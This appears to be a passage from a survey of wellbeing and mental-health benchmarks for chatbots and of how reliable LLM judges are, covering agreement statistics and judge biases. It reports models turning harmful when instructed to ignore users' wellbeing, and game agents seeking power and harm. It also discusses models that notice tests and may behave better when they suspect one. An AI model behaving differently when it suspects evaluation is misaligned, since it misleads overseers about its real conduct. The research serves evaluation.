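At o3's actual scores, the averaging rule lowers its overall score by less than two points. Including faith lowers it more, since without it the geometric mean of the other six dimensions is 78. Under this rule, ten more points for faith would raise o3's overall score by about two points, while ten more for finances would raise it by only one.

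The faith score combines three quite different results. The o3 model answered 74% of the factual questions about religion correctly and scored 43 for advice about faith. It scored only 25 for how it dealt with faith in its answers to other questions where a judge thought faith was relevant. A religious user might want advice about retirement savings to include a religious perspective, but many other users wouldn't.

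Benchmarks can also score the same reply differently. Hilliard and colleagues give the minimum score both to harmful answers and to useless ones that only defer to someone else. ImpactBench counts recommending professional mental health support as desirable, and offering a diagnosis without a clinician as harmful. "I can't tell you what this is, please see a doctor" could therefore do well on ImpactBench and get zero from Hilliard and colleagues, even if both judges read it correctly.

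### When the instructions change

The same model can also behave very differently under different instructions. HumaneBench, from the American organisation Building Humane Technology, tests this. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* lists the principles HumaneBench uses as its standard, including respect for users' attention, meaningful choices, healthy relationships and long-term well-being. The researchers gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*.

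Each model answered under three conditions: its default settings, instructions to prioritise well-being, and instructions to disregard it. The models behaved acceptably by default, but 67% turned harmful after a simple prompt to ignore people's interests, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved well under that prompt. Two of the three language models used as judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were among these four. Judges from companies with no model in the test would have been more convincing, although the overlap doesn't show that the two models favoured themselves.

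The worst-case score is of little use to someone using a chatbot with sensible default instructions. It may be more useful to a regulator, because a business that builds a companion app on someone else's model usually writes the instructions itself and may want users to stay as long as possible. The benchmark measures what such a business could get the model to do, but not how many businesses try.

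### Allocations and actions

Conversation benchmarks mostly involve one user at a time. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Social Welfare Function benchmark, in which a model has to divide work among a group. In each of 63 cases, the model assigns mathematics problems and factual questions one by one to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Each task counts as a job opportunity, so a recipient that gets more tasks has more "welfare".

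No LLM judge is involved. A formula scores the result:

score = (1 − Gini) × return

The return is the number of successful tasks divided by their cost. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when all recipients get the same number of tasks. If an allocator shares all the tasks equally among *k* of the 12 recipients, the Gini coefficient is 1 − k/12, so the fairness part of the score is k/12. Anyone who uses the formula therefore accepts that splitting the work equally among the best three recipients is better than splitting it equally among all 12 only if the return is more than four times as high.

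Shi and colleagues compared 20 models with several simple rules. The final scores below differ slightly from the products of the two columns before them, presumably because they are averages over many cases.

| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that favours whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule that favours the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
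| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, putting output before equality. But a far more one-sided rule outscored every model, which suggests instead that the models chose recipients poorly. Compared with random choice, GPT-5-High roughly halved fairness and raised the return by only 31%. The researchers found that models like it relied too much on the initial ratings they were given for each recipient and too little on how the recipients then performed.

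The models' results also changed with the set-up. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence explanations, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average but lowered the return by about 6 points. A score from this benchmark therefore describes a model under particular instructions, as a HumaneBench score does. It also doesn't measure effects on people's lives, because the recipients are programs and a real worker may already have more work than they want.

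An older benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, scores the consequences of an AI player's choices in 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. Alexander Pan, Jun Shern Chan and colleagues introduced it in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). The player earns points for reaching goals in the story. The researchers had GPT-4 label scenes for harm to other characters, unethical acts and attempts to gain power, and added up the labels along each player's path. Players trained only to earn points tended to do more harm, and instructions to behave ethically reduced that harm.

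This design has an advantage over most conversation benchmarks because the story is already written, so the score can include the consequences of a lie that ruins another character. But what happens to the characters is decided by the writers, who often reward betrayal in adventure games.

Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, doesn't use fixed cases, so its auditor model can follow up a suspicious action that no benchmark author foresaw. This makes results harder to compare, because two models may face different situations after the first few moves. In January 2026, Anthropic released a second version, which added new scenarios and a check on whether the auditor's next move would look artificial to the model under test.

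### Simulated people

The learner in ImpactBench who is torn between a design course and a programming course never enrols in either, so a judge can find that the chatbot invited the learner to weigh the options, but not whether this helped. MIT Media Lab likewise says of its own results that passing a metric for supporting agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Transluce's measure of delusion reinforcement is better supported, since clinicians have good reasons to expect harm from agreeing with a delusion. Less dramatic behaviour, such as giving a recommendation instead of asking a question, could help or harm the user.

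Simulated users also affect which behaviour appears. ImpactBench gives its simulated users typing errors and planned moves. The planned moves reduced disagreement between repeated runs from 18.9% to 6.1%, measured by which objectives the conversation had covered. Experts rated 81.4% of the sampled conversations as realistic and 70.9% as putting significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot.

A simulated conversation can be realistic without being typical. Real users lose interest after one reply, come back three days later, leave out the important fact or ask a friend. A test in which a simulated user keeps pressing for six turns can also miss a fault that takes three months of reassurance to develop.

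Comparing simulated conversations with real ones is a better check than asking whether the simulations look plausible. *K-Bench* made this comparison, which its researchers believe was a first for a mental health benchmark. To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of the simulated users in VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk.

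### Models that notice the test

A model may also detect that its user isn't real. Some models have written during an evaluation that they may be being tested. Such a remark doesn't show that the model was convinced, and even conviction wouldn't prove that it behaved differently as a result. But if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the results would overstate how well it behaves with real people.

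A benchmark could greatly overstate how well a model behaves with real users. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of the conversations it classifies as likely tests and in 70% of the others. If it classifies 80% of benchmark conversations as likely tests, it scores 90%. If it classifies only 5% of conversations with real users that way, it behaves well in about 71% of them.

This complicates comparisons between old and new models. Part of the fall in delusion reinforcement that Transluce measured could come from newer models being better at recognising a simulated patient. That is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because developers have had strong reasons to train models not to reinforce delusions, and a model that has learned to avoid this in tests will probably avoid it elsewhere too. But simulated conversations alone can't show how much of the improvement carries over to real ones.

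Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but that reasoning can be incomplete. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. More realistic scenarios help reduce suspicion, as do records of real conversations, in which at least the user's side is genuine. However, researchers can't see how the user in a recorded conversation would have responded to a different reply.

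## Comparing automated evaluators with human experts

Researchers usually check an automated evaluator by having experts score some of the same cases and calculating how often the two agree. The experts' verdicts serve as the reference score, which is the score researchers trust more.

The usefulness of this check depends on how researchers run it. Experts who see the judge's verdict first may go along with it. A sample with hardly any bad answers can't show whether the judge would catch one. And if only one expert reads each case, researchers can't tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or something experts also disagree about.

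Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies and found that, where researchers had compared LLM judges with experts, the two often showed moderate to strong agreement, though this varied a lot between tasks. The studies also measured agreement in different ways, so their results are hard to compare.

### Agreement beyond chance

An automated evaluator can agree with experts on most cases and still be useless. If experts consider 950 of 1,000 chatbot replies safe and 50 unsafe, an evaluator that calls every reply safe agrees with them 95% of the time but misses every unsafe reply.

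Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the raters would agree if each kept their overall share of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them at random. Here the judge labels every case "safe" and the experts label 95% of them "safe", so chance agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

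A second judge catches 25 of the 50 unsafe replies and wrongly flags 25 safe ones. It also agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.47.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. A judge that correctly labels 90% of safe replies and 90% of unsafe ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the replies in the sample are unsafe, but only 0.43 if 5% are. Comparing kappas from two studies with different shares of bad answers can therefore be misleading.

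Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, but it works with any number of raters and can penalize small disagreements on a scale less than large ones.

### The experts who checked ImpactBench

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 19 outside experts rate conversations from the benchmark for themselves. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, and kappa was 0.667. These two figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, which is what you get when one of the raters passes half of the cases:

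(0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

The judge therefore got two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the judge's own inconsistency. When the researchers ran it three times on the same 240 conversations, pairs of runs gave the same verdict only 88.3% of the time on average.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. Only 36 of the 162 conversations they reviewed had more than one reviewer, and these covered four behaviours. Alpha was about 0.5 for three of the behaviours, including whether the chatbot suggested taking a break. It was 0.12 for the fourth, whether the chatbot guided a learner through a problem in manageable steps. Two experts choosing between pass, borderline and fail gave the same answer 44% of the time.

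Nine conversations per behaviour is a very small sample. Still, learning is also where ImpactBench's ten models scored worst, and there is reason to be careful with that result. If experts can't agree on what guiding a learner looks like, there is no firm standard for checking a judge's verdict on it.

The reviewers' comments suggest why they disagreed. Some asked whether "real-world" social connection includes talking to friends online. Others questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. A more accurate judge wouldn't help with either question, because somebody first has to decide what the criterion means.

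In a separate check, ten of the project's own experts reviewed 87 of the judge's verdicts along with its explanations. They agreed with 80.5%, disagreed with 6.9%, and were unsure about the remaining 12.6%. They could answer "unsure" when reasonable readings of the criterion led to different verdicts.

### A test for suicide risk

Clinicians have guidelines for responding to suicide risk, so they should agree more easily about this than about a chatbot's teaching style. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) compared clinicians with an LLM judge on VERA-MH, the automated suicide-risk test.

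The comparison used ten simulated users, whose risk of suicide ranged from none to immediate. Each talked to three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro). Three language models each played all ten users, which made 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each, and three clinicians read each conversation. They and the automated judge filled in the same 30-item form, which covered whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. Each of these five behaviours could be rated as best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to do harm, potentially very harmful, or not relevant.

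Agreement among the three clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.77. Agreement between the GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' consensus, defined as the rating that at least two of them gave, was 0.81. Three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that the judge was more reliable than a clinician. A majority vote cancels out many individual errors, which makes a consensus easier to match than one clinician's opinion. When Bentley counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76. The judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other, which is still a good result for such a difficult subject.

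The harmful behaviour an automated judge misses matters more than its average performance. The clinicians' consensus was that the chatbot's behaviour was potentially very harmful in 106 of 450 ratings. The best of the four automated judges identified 90 of these and the worst identified 82, so the judges missed between 15% and 23%.

The clinicians and the automated judge sometimes objected to different things. In 10% of their ratings on AI limits, the clinicians gave the worst mark because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a particular condition. The judge did this in 1.1% of its ratings.

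When two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "potentially very harmful", the two ends of the scale. This is partly because of how the rating form works. A single failing, such as not naming a 24-hour crisis line, can be enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who agree about almost everything in a conversation may still give it opposite ratings.

The simulated users were only moderately convincing. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave them an average of 3.4 for how convincing they were as people with mental health problems and 2.9 for how they communicated, and some clinicians found them repetitive. The simulated users also often failed to follow their instructions about how openly to discuss suicidal thoughts. Clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. This weakens the test, because a chatbot is most likely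 to miss guarded users.

Spring Health built VERA-MH and paid for this study. All the authors worked for the company and held shares in it. The clinicians were also employees, who had trained together on the form and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The company has published the code, conversations and ratings, so outsiders can check the analysis. But colleagues who share training and company guidelines probably agree more than strangers would, as Bentley acknowledges, and nobody yet knows how well the judge would match clinicians from elsewhere.

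### Good rankings, generous marks

An LLM judge may assess one quality of a reply well and another badly. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, using a dataset called MentalAlign-70k. They took 1,000 single-turn conversations from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, or 70,000 ratings per judge.

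The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the models being rated, and close to 0 when nearly all of it comes from differences between the raters. One version, called consistency, ignores constant gaps between raters, so a judge that gave every model exactly one point more than the experts did would still get a 1. The table shows the range across the four judges.

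| Attribute | Group | Consistency with experts | Judge's average minus experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cognitive | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | Cognitive | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | Emotional | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | Emotional | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
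| Understanding | Emotional | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that automated judges are reliable on cognitive attributes such as guidance and less precise on empathy. This holds for guidance and informativeness, but the judges did worst on relevance and safety, which are also cognitive attributes.

The judges ranked models for empathy much as the experts did, but gave much higher scores. GPT-4o gave an average empathy score of 4.78, compared with 3.96 from the experts for the same replies. A hospital might be able to use this judge to choose the most empathetic of several chatbots, but if it required a minimum score of 4.5, it would approve chatbots that experts would reject. The agreement on ranking is also uncertain because each judge's result is based on only nine models. For GPT-4o on empathy, the 95% confidence interval for consistency runs from 0.33 to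 0.89.

On safety, by contrast, the judges gave scores close to the experts' but ranked the models differently. This may be partly because the models hardly differed. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, so small disagreements are enough to change the ranking. The low consistency in ranking doesn't show whether a judge would miss a dangerous reply.

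All these figures compare each model's average over 1,000 conversations. They are useful for choosing between models, but they provide very little evidence about whether a judge is right about a particular reply.

### Sentences that judges missed

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined single replies, down to individual sentences. It used 100 real questions posted on CounselChat, a website where licensed therapists answer the public. The researchers collected answers to each question from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and added the therapist's answer with the most upvotes. A hundred American mental health professionals then rated the answers, five to each answer, without knowing who or what had written them. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was between 0.72 and 0.83 on the five rating scales.

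Nine LLM judges scored the same answers as the professionals, using the same criteria. Most gave higher marks than the professionals, and they often gave language models' answers perfect or nearly perfect scores for factual accuracy. Every judge gave every source of answers the lowest possible toxicity score, even though professionals had marked some of the answers as harmful or dismissive.

The researchers also asked the judges to pick out problem sentences, and compared their choices with the sentences that at least two professionals had marked. Most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences. They did somewhat better at finding medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, but none found it reliably.

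Li, Yao and colleagues also point out that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals ranked it below. The professionals' averages were only 0.02 apart (3.26 and 3.28), so this is weaker evidence than it sounds and much less worrying than the missed sentences.

For a second test, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular failures, such as recommending a specific medication or sounding apathetic. Nine models answered them, and five other practitioners marked whether each answer contained the failure. Eight LLM judges did the same, given a definition and an example of each failure.

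The most accurate judge was right 74% of the time. A judge that never reported a failure would have done about as well, because the practitioners found the failure in only about 26% of the answers. The F1 score is a better measure here. It combines the share of real failures that a judge finds with the share of its reported failures that are real. It runs from 0 to 1, and the best judge scored 0.50.

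The judge may have done so much better on VERA-MH because of the detailed form, which replaces a general impression with specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the second CounselBench test had clear definitions too. The clinicians at Spring Health had also practised applying the form in the same way, which makes their ratings a more consistent standard for comparison. And some of these judges, such as GPT-3.5, are very old by now. Newer models may well catch more, but the comparison would have to be rerun to find out.

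OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1 as the judge for its medical benchmark, HealthBench, fits the idea that specific questions help. Physicians decided whether replies met particular criteria, and OpenAI measured how often the judge and individual physicians agreed with other physicians' verdicts. In five of the benchmark's seven themes, the judge agreed with those verdicts more than the average physician did. This is a respectable result, but physicians often disagreed about the criteria, which makes the average physician easier to beat.

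### When more than one answer is right

All of these comparisons assume that each case has one correct rating and that the experts' majority has found it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when it doesn't. ("Gold label" is the field's term for a rating that researchers treat as correct.)

A chatbot might tell someone with a loan, "I'd pay it off, but it's up to you." A thoughtful expert who is asked whether the chatbot left the choice to the user might consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable. If the form allows only one answer, the expert has to pick one, perhaps out of habit, and the record then looks the same as if the expert had been sure.

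This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. For example, 100 replies might include 60 that are clear and 40 that are ambiguous in this way. On the ambiguous ones, the experts think either answer is fine but always choose "yes" when they have to pick one.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear replies judged correctly (of 60) | 48 | 57 |
| Ambiguous replies where it says "yes" (of 40) | 40 | 20 |
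| Agreement with the experts' recorded answers | 88% | 77% |
| Replies where its verdict is reasonable | 88% | 97% |

The usual method selects judge A over judge B because A shares the experts' habit on cases where the answer doesn't matter, even though B makes only a quarter as many mistakes that matter.

Guerdan and colleagues found this problem in practice when they used five commercial language models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge ranked best by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one they chose with a method that allows for several reasonable ratings. The loss could be larger or smaller for a judge of welfare, but whether a reply is too directive or too warm seems at least as open to interpretation as whether a comment is toxic.

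When raters must choose between acceptable answers, the main proposed remedy is to let them tick every answer they consider reasonable. Another is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both answers would do. Researchers can then distinguish real differences of opinion, careless mistakes, and arbitrary choices between acceptable answers, which look identical in ordinary ratings.

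The distinction also affects how to interpret a low alpha. If raters were careless, more training should help. If they had good reasons to disagree, training will still raise alpha, but only by teaching everyone the same convention, which doesn't make their ratings more valid.

### Replacing an expert

A hospital deciding whether to use an automated evaluator could ask whether the evaluator is as good as the person who would otherwise do the work, since it doesn't need to be perfect. In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror turned this question into a statistical procedure, the alternative annotator test, which needs at least three human raters and a modest sample of cases.

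The test leaves out one rater at a time. Suppose three doctors, Ahmed, Beth and Carla, have rated 100 replies. The researcher leaves out Ahmed and checks, for each reply, whether his rating or the automated judge's is closer to Beth's and Carla's. A tie counts for both. The judge might do at least as well as Ahmed on 82 replies, and Ahmed at least as well as the judge on 90.

Ahmed scores slightly better on these numbers but is far more expensive, so the test gives the judge an allowance, which might be 0.2 for expert raters. The judge beats Ahmed if its score of 0.82 exceeds 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 by more than chance could explain, which it does here. The researcher then repeats the comparison, leaving out Beth and then Carla. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the doctors.

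This is fairer than comparing a judge with a consensus, for the same reason that 0.76 was the fairer figure for VERA-MH. The allowance is harder to defend. It makes sense when nobody would otherwise read the replies, but for suicide risk, 0.2 is a large allowance to make to save money. In its simplest form, the test also counts every disagreement equally, so a judge could pass by being excellent on routine cases and poor on the few dangerous ones.

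### Correcting a judge's average

Researchers often use an automated judge only to estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are safe. They can correct the judge's bias with a sample of expert labels, but Dorner and colleagues showed that this does only a limited amount to reduce the number of expert labels needed. Guerdan and colleagues mention a common version of this correction, prediction-powered inference.

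Here is how it works for 10,000 replies, of which a judge calls 90% safe. Experts read a random sample of 200:

| In the sample of 200 | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 154 | 22 |
| Judge: unsafe | 4 | 20 |

The judge rated 176 of these replies safe (88%) and the experts rated 158 safe (79%), so the judge overestimated the share of safe replies by 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from the judge's 90% for all 10,000 replies gives a corrected figure of 81%.

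The experts' 79% could have served as an estimate without the judge. But the judge found slightly fewer safe replies in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few more bad replies than usual. The correction accounts for this and reduces the margin of error from about 5.6 points either way to about 4.9. The researchers would have needed about 270 expert labels, instead of 200, to get the same precision without the judge. This gain is useful but modest, and the corrected figure is far better than the judge's uncorrected 90%.

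The correction works only if the sample is drawn at random from the same replies. An error that a judge made 9% of the time with last year's chatbot may be more or less common with this year's. The correction also fixes only the average. The judge still labels 22 unsafe replies in the sample as safe, and presumably about 1,100 in the whole set, and the researcher doesn't know which ones they are.

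Guerdan and colleagues' objection applies here too. If the experts had to choose arbitrarily between two reasonable answers, the correction moves the judge's average towards those arbitrary choices.

### What experts can't see

Neither human experts nor an automated judge can see from a transcript what happened next. The professionals in CounselBench never learned whether the person felt better, and VERA-MH included no real person to follow up with.

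Clinicians' opinions are still evidence, because clinicians have seen how real patients react. If they say that a reply could push a suicidal person closer to suicide, it would be foolish to wait for proof. Their opinions are less reliable for milder advice, because the effects are smaller and clinicians rarely find out about them.

Experts also apply the standards of their profession, which may differ from what helps a particular reader. In CounselBench, an answer could lose marks for suggesting mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, because professionals thought such techniques needed tailoring and supervision. Like ImpactBench's rule against diagnosing, this standard is better suited to people who can see a professional than to people who can't. A judge that learned to flag every such answer would agree more with the experts, but it's unclear whether it would recognise helpful answers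 any better.

Visitors to CounselChat and the professionals seem to have valued different things. The therapists' answers in the study had the most upvotes, yet the professionals rated them lowest of the four sets of answers, at 2.60 out of 5 overall. The professionals may have been right, since an upvote is a quick reaction from someone who may not even have the problem. But neither group knew how the advice turned out.

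An automated judge can agree well with experts and still be a poor measure of welfare. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with experts' ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with how much the advice improved people's lives. If the judge's departures from the experts are unrelated to welfare, its own correlation with welfare is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the departures are related to welfare, that correlation could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. At the bottom of that range, people tend to do worse with the advice that the judge scores higher. To rule out a negative correlation when the judge's correlation with experts is 0.8, the experts' own correlation with welfare must be at least 0.6.

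Estimating the first of these correlations takes a few hundred expert ratings, while estimating the second requires following up with the people who received the advice to find out how they are doing.

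## Experiments on what biases an evaluator's verdict

Researchers can learn a lot about an automated judge without asking experts for ratings or following up with users. They keep the AI's answer the same, change one other thing, and see whether the verdict changes. Some changes should affect the verdict and others shouldn't. For example, the verdict on advice to pay off a loan should change if the user is about to lose their job, but not if the judge reads that advice second instead of first.

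If swapping the order of two answers changes which one wins, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Researchers can detect this error without knowing which answer is better. But this test would not detect a judge that gave every answer 5 out of 7, so researchers also have to check that verdicts change when they should.

### The same advice for two people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. It suggests losing one or two pounds a week at most, eating slightly less, never going below 1,200 calories a day and building up exercise gradually. This is reasonable advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family. But a calorie target could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia, has few friends and lives with a depressed mother.

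In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) tested how much an LLM judge's verdict depends on knowing who the user is. They based questions about health and money on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

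OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm was and whether the answer had adequate safeguards. It scored each answer twice, once for a generic user and once when given a client's profile. The table gives the range of average scores across the three chatbots.

| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
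|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 to 5.1 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.1 to 5.4 | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.4 to 4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, the scores for the same answers fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). A company that published only the first row would slightly understate how safe the answers are for its least vulnerable users and greatly overstate it for the users most likely to be harmed.

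Real users often tell a chatbot something about themselves, which might improve its answers enough to close the gap. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question and collected new answers. For each theme, such as managing debt, ten professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two groups largely agreed, and their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

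Disclosure raised the score for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge given no information about them. Choosing which facts to disclose by professional relevance, rather than by how likely users were to share them, made no significant difference. People may disclose less in practice than they say they would, or more over a long conversation.

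The main weakness of both studies is that no human experts checked the judge's scores. A judge might mark an answer down whenever the profile contains alarming facts, even ones unrelated to the question. Researchers could test this by having a client with heavy debts ask about a sprained ankle. The researchers trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and the anorexia example makes the direction easy to believe. As a remedy, giving the judge a profile is practical in a benchmark, where somebody can write one, but much harder with transcripts from real users.

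### Which answer comes first

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, showing them each pair in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the position next to the article. In 52% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first when the article was placed before the summaries, but it favoured the second summary when the article was placed after them.

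The summaries were of nearly equal length and similar content, so the judges may have fallen back on position when they had little else to go on. But carelessness alone can't explain the highest rates. If a judge names the better answer with probability *p* regardless of order, and its two verdicts are independent, they conflict with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a reversal rate of 55% across four families of open models, and 79% for one of them, Gemma 2. Those judges must have been following position to some extent.

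The models in that test are now old, and many newer ones do better. Norman and colleagues measured how far each of their 21 judges was from choosing the first answer half the time. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

A judge's good result on one task may not carry over to another, so anyone using a judge to compare advice would have to test it on advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed by only 4.1 points in that test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary there, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 72% of questions.

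The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. This cancels a pure preference for one position but doubles the number of comparisons. As Awuni and colleagues point out, it also discards information, because a judge with a real but weak preference for one answer may still choose by position, and the result is recorded as a tie.

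Zarei and colleagues let the judge call two summaries equal and had it analyse them on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging each criterion without them. Compared with asking which summary was better overall, the combination reduced disagreement in seven of eight settings and increased it in the eighth. Much of the new consistency came from judges calling the summaries equal both times, which they did in 51% to 67% of cases. They named the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. A tie may be the right verdict for near-identical summaries, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between two chatbots.

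A judge that scores one answer at a time against a rubric has no second answer to swap, so it avoids this bias altogether.

### Length and confident wording

Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Winning summaries were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones. To equalise the lengths, they had a program count the words in each summary and report to the model how far it was from the target, repeating this until the length was right. The longer summary's share of wins then fell to 57%. This method changes the answers rather than the judge, and it suits summaries better than advice, since a person in trouble may need a longer reply.

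Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, compared with about 0.25 for the first drafts of the summaries. The two results come from different judges and tasks. A preference for longer text also isn't always a mistake, because the longer text may contain more of what the reader needs.

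*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these possibilities better. When one answer was a padded version of the other, a Llama model and two others preferred the padded version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When one answer was shorter because part of it was missing, all of them usually chose the complete one. How well remedies worked also depended on the model. Of 20 combinations of judge and remedy tested on MT-Bench, only two improved results significantly after correction for the number of tests, by 11.5 and 7.5 points.

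Padding can greatly affect an evaluator's verdict on medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long clinical answers still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) cites an older study, from 2024, in which LLM judges tended to favour confidently phrased and emotionally neutral answers. If current judges still do, they would unfairly favour "pay off the loan" over "it depends on how secure your job is", even though the second answer might be much better for the user.

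### A judge's own text

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may really be the best. To tell these apart, Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges did this, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest.

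Removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate the bias, and telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

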